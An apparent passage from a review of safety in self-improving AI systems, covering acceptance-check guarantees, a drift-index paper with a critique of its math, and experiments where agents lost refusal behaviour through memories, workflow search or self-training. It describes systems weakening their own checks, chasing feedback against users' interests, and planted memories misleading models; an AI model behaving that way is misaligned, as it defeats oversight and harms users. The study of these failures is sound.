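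Moser and colleagues proved that a bounded test guarantees only a better test score. Wang and colleagues can guarantee true improvement because they define the true error as the average error on data from the same unchanging source as the validation set, so the test can be wrong only if the sample is, by chance, unrepresentative. The test in the six-task example has a different flaw. It never registers a slow answer, and adding more tasks with the same time limit wouldn't help. The assumption of an unchanging source also fails for a system like the video site's software, which alters its own data.

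The guarantee also depends on the check staying in place. A system that can edit its own acceptance check may have a reason to weaken it, because the check blocks changes that look useful. The developers could make the check unalterable, enforce it from outside, or require every change to the check to pass a separate test, which would also need protection. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress.

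*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human correction. RLHF and similar methods give a system a finite number of corrections and rely on it to generalise from them. If its capacity has grown without limit, it might satisfy every correction and behave in any way elsewhere, much as the polynomial fits 20 labels. This is a real concern, but a system can still generalise well without the guarantee, as neural networks routinely do with far more capacity than bounds of this kind would allow.

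### Measuring drift from the starting point

No check is perfect, so developers may also want to measure how far a system has moved from where it began. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current response to a task with its original response and combines four differences between them into a number between 0 and 1.

| Difference | How it is measured | Weight |
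|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Distance between numerical representations of the two texts | 0.38 |
| Spread of responses | Distance between the original and recent collections of responses | 0.29 |
| Structure | Length, number of lines, lists, blocks of code and so on | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary | Difference in how often each word or token appears | 0.12 |

The weights came from a small calibration exercise in which people labelled responses as drifted or not. Comparing each version with the original rather than the previous one is a sound choice.

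But the index measures changes in text, which may have little to do with goals. It registers drift when a model corrects a wrong answer, because the meaning has changed, yet adding the word "not" to a safety instruction hardly changes the text's vocabulary or structure.

Sahoo and colleagues tried the method on 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that test truthfulness, with up to 20 rounds of improvement for each. In each new round, the model, Qwen3-8B, received feedback on its last response and tried again without being retrained, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that change their own weights or code. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. The model broke none of the stated constraints in programming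 or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, including 91 times by making something up.

These self-reported results are weak evidence that the safeguards work. The researchers didn't run the same tasks without the safeguards, and only say that drift would probably have been higher. One of their rules stops a task when its index passes the threshold, which by itself helps keep the average down. They scored quality against reference answers and based the feedback on those scores, so the feedback may have guided the model towards the answers. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in some places and about 91% in others.

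### Does drift grow with the square root of time?

Sahoo and colleagues also say that if quality goes up and down with no average trend, expected drift grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds. If that were true, it would be very reassuring, because a hundred times as many rounds would raise the bound on expected drift only tenfold.

Let Dₖ be the drift after k rounds and qₖ the change in quality in round k. The derivation assumes that drift in any round changes by at most a constant L times the size of the quality change:

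|Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁| ≤ L|qₖ|

Adding this up over C rounds gives

D_C ≤ D₀ + L(|q₁| + |q₂| + … + |q_C|)

Up to here the argument is correct. The paper then treats the expected value of the bracket as μC plus a term that grows with √C, where μ is the average quality change, so that only the √C term remains when μ = 0. But the bracket adds up the sizes of the changes, so increases and decreases don't cancel. If quality moves up or down by 0.02 each round with equal probability, the bracket is exactly 0.02C, or 2 after 100 rounds. The typical size of the net change in quality, q₁ + q₂ + … + q_C, does grow with √C, reaching 0.2 after 100 rounds. The correct bound is therefore linear in C. In this example, with L = 1, it passes 1 after 50 rounds and no longer constrains the index, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

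Under the stated assumption, drift could grow linearly, though a linear upper bound doesn't prove that it does. Drift might rise by 0.02 in every round whether quality went up or down, at least until it reached the top of the scale. The square-root claim would follow from a stronger assumption, that the difference in drift between *any* two rounds is at most L times the difference in quality between them. But then a model that returned to its original quality would also have to return to its original level of drift. There is no reason to expect that, because two versions can be equally good at programming and differ in everything else.

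In a further result, the paper assumes that each round multiplies existing drift by L, and shows that drift settles at a finite level if L is below 1. The assumption about quality changes limits only how much drift a round can add, and doesn't reduce existing drift.

### Safety loss in agents that improve themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several kinds of self-improvement in current agents and measured what the agents lost. In most cases the loss was large.

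A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies from its past work and consulted them later, while its weights did not change. After three rounds of this on ordinary software problems, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Another system searched for a better workflow, the sequence of steps in which a language model drafts, checks and combines answers. After 20 rounds of search on programming problems, its refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and picked the best. When the request was harmful, it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

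Models trained on problems they had generated themselves also became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent with a memory of past cases behaved stably for dozens of rounds and then collapsed at round 60, so a developer extrapolating from the first fifty rounds would have had no warning. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds bring good ratings.

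The researchers also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand and gave them to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the memories, the models never behaved unsafely on the test requests. With them, top models repeated whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. In one case, the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Because the researchers chose the memories, this shows how easily such memories can mislead a model, not how often an agent would collect them by itself.

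This is value drift relative to the original agent's refusals, because nothing the agents learned about programming justified the change. An agent that only gained a bad memory may recover when somebody deletes it, but deleting a memory can't undo a change to a model's weights.

Simple repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a warning to the workflow raised the refusal rate there from 5.6% to 13.1%. For one self-trained model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

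These experiments are much closer to present practice than the Gödel machine. Wang and colleagues describe open-ended systems that revise their own code and tools and keep the changes that do well on benchmarks, without using proofs. Moser and colleagues give the example of automated research, in which one language model proposes ideas and runs experiments, and another model or a scripted rubric reviews the results. Such systems have fixed time limits and consider a limited number of proposals, so the impossibility of a perfect check matters less for them than the gap between the score and what people want.

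The workflow experiment is the simplest example of the gap. The system didn't tamper with its acceptance check, which worked as designed. The check selected the workflow that solved the most programming problems, and it didn't count refusals. Adding refusals to the score would probably have prevented this particular loss, if the developers had thought of it before the search began.
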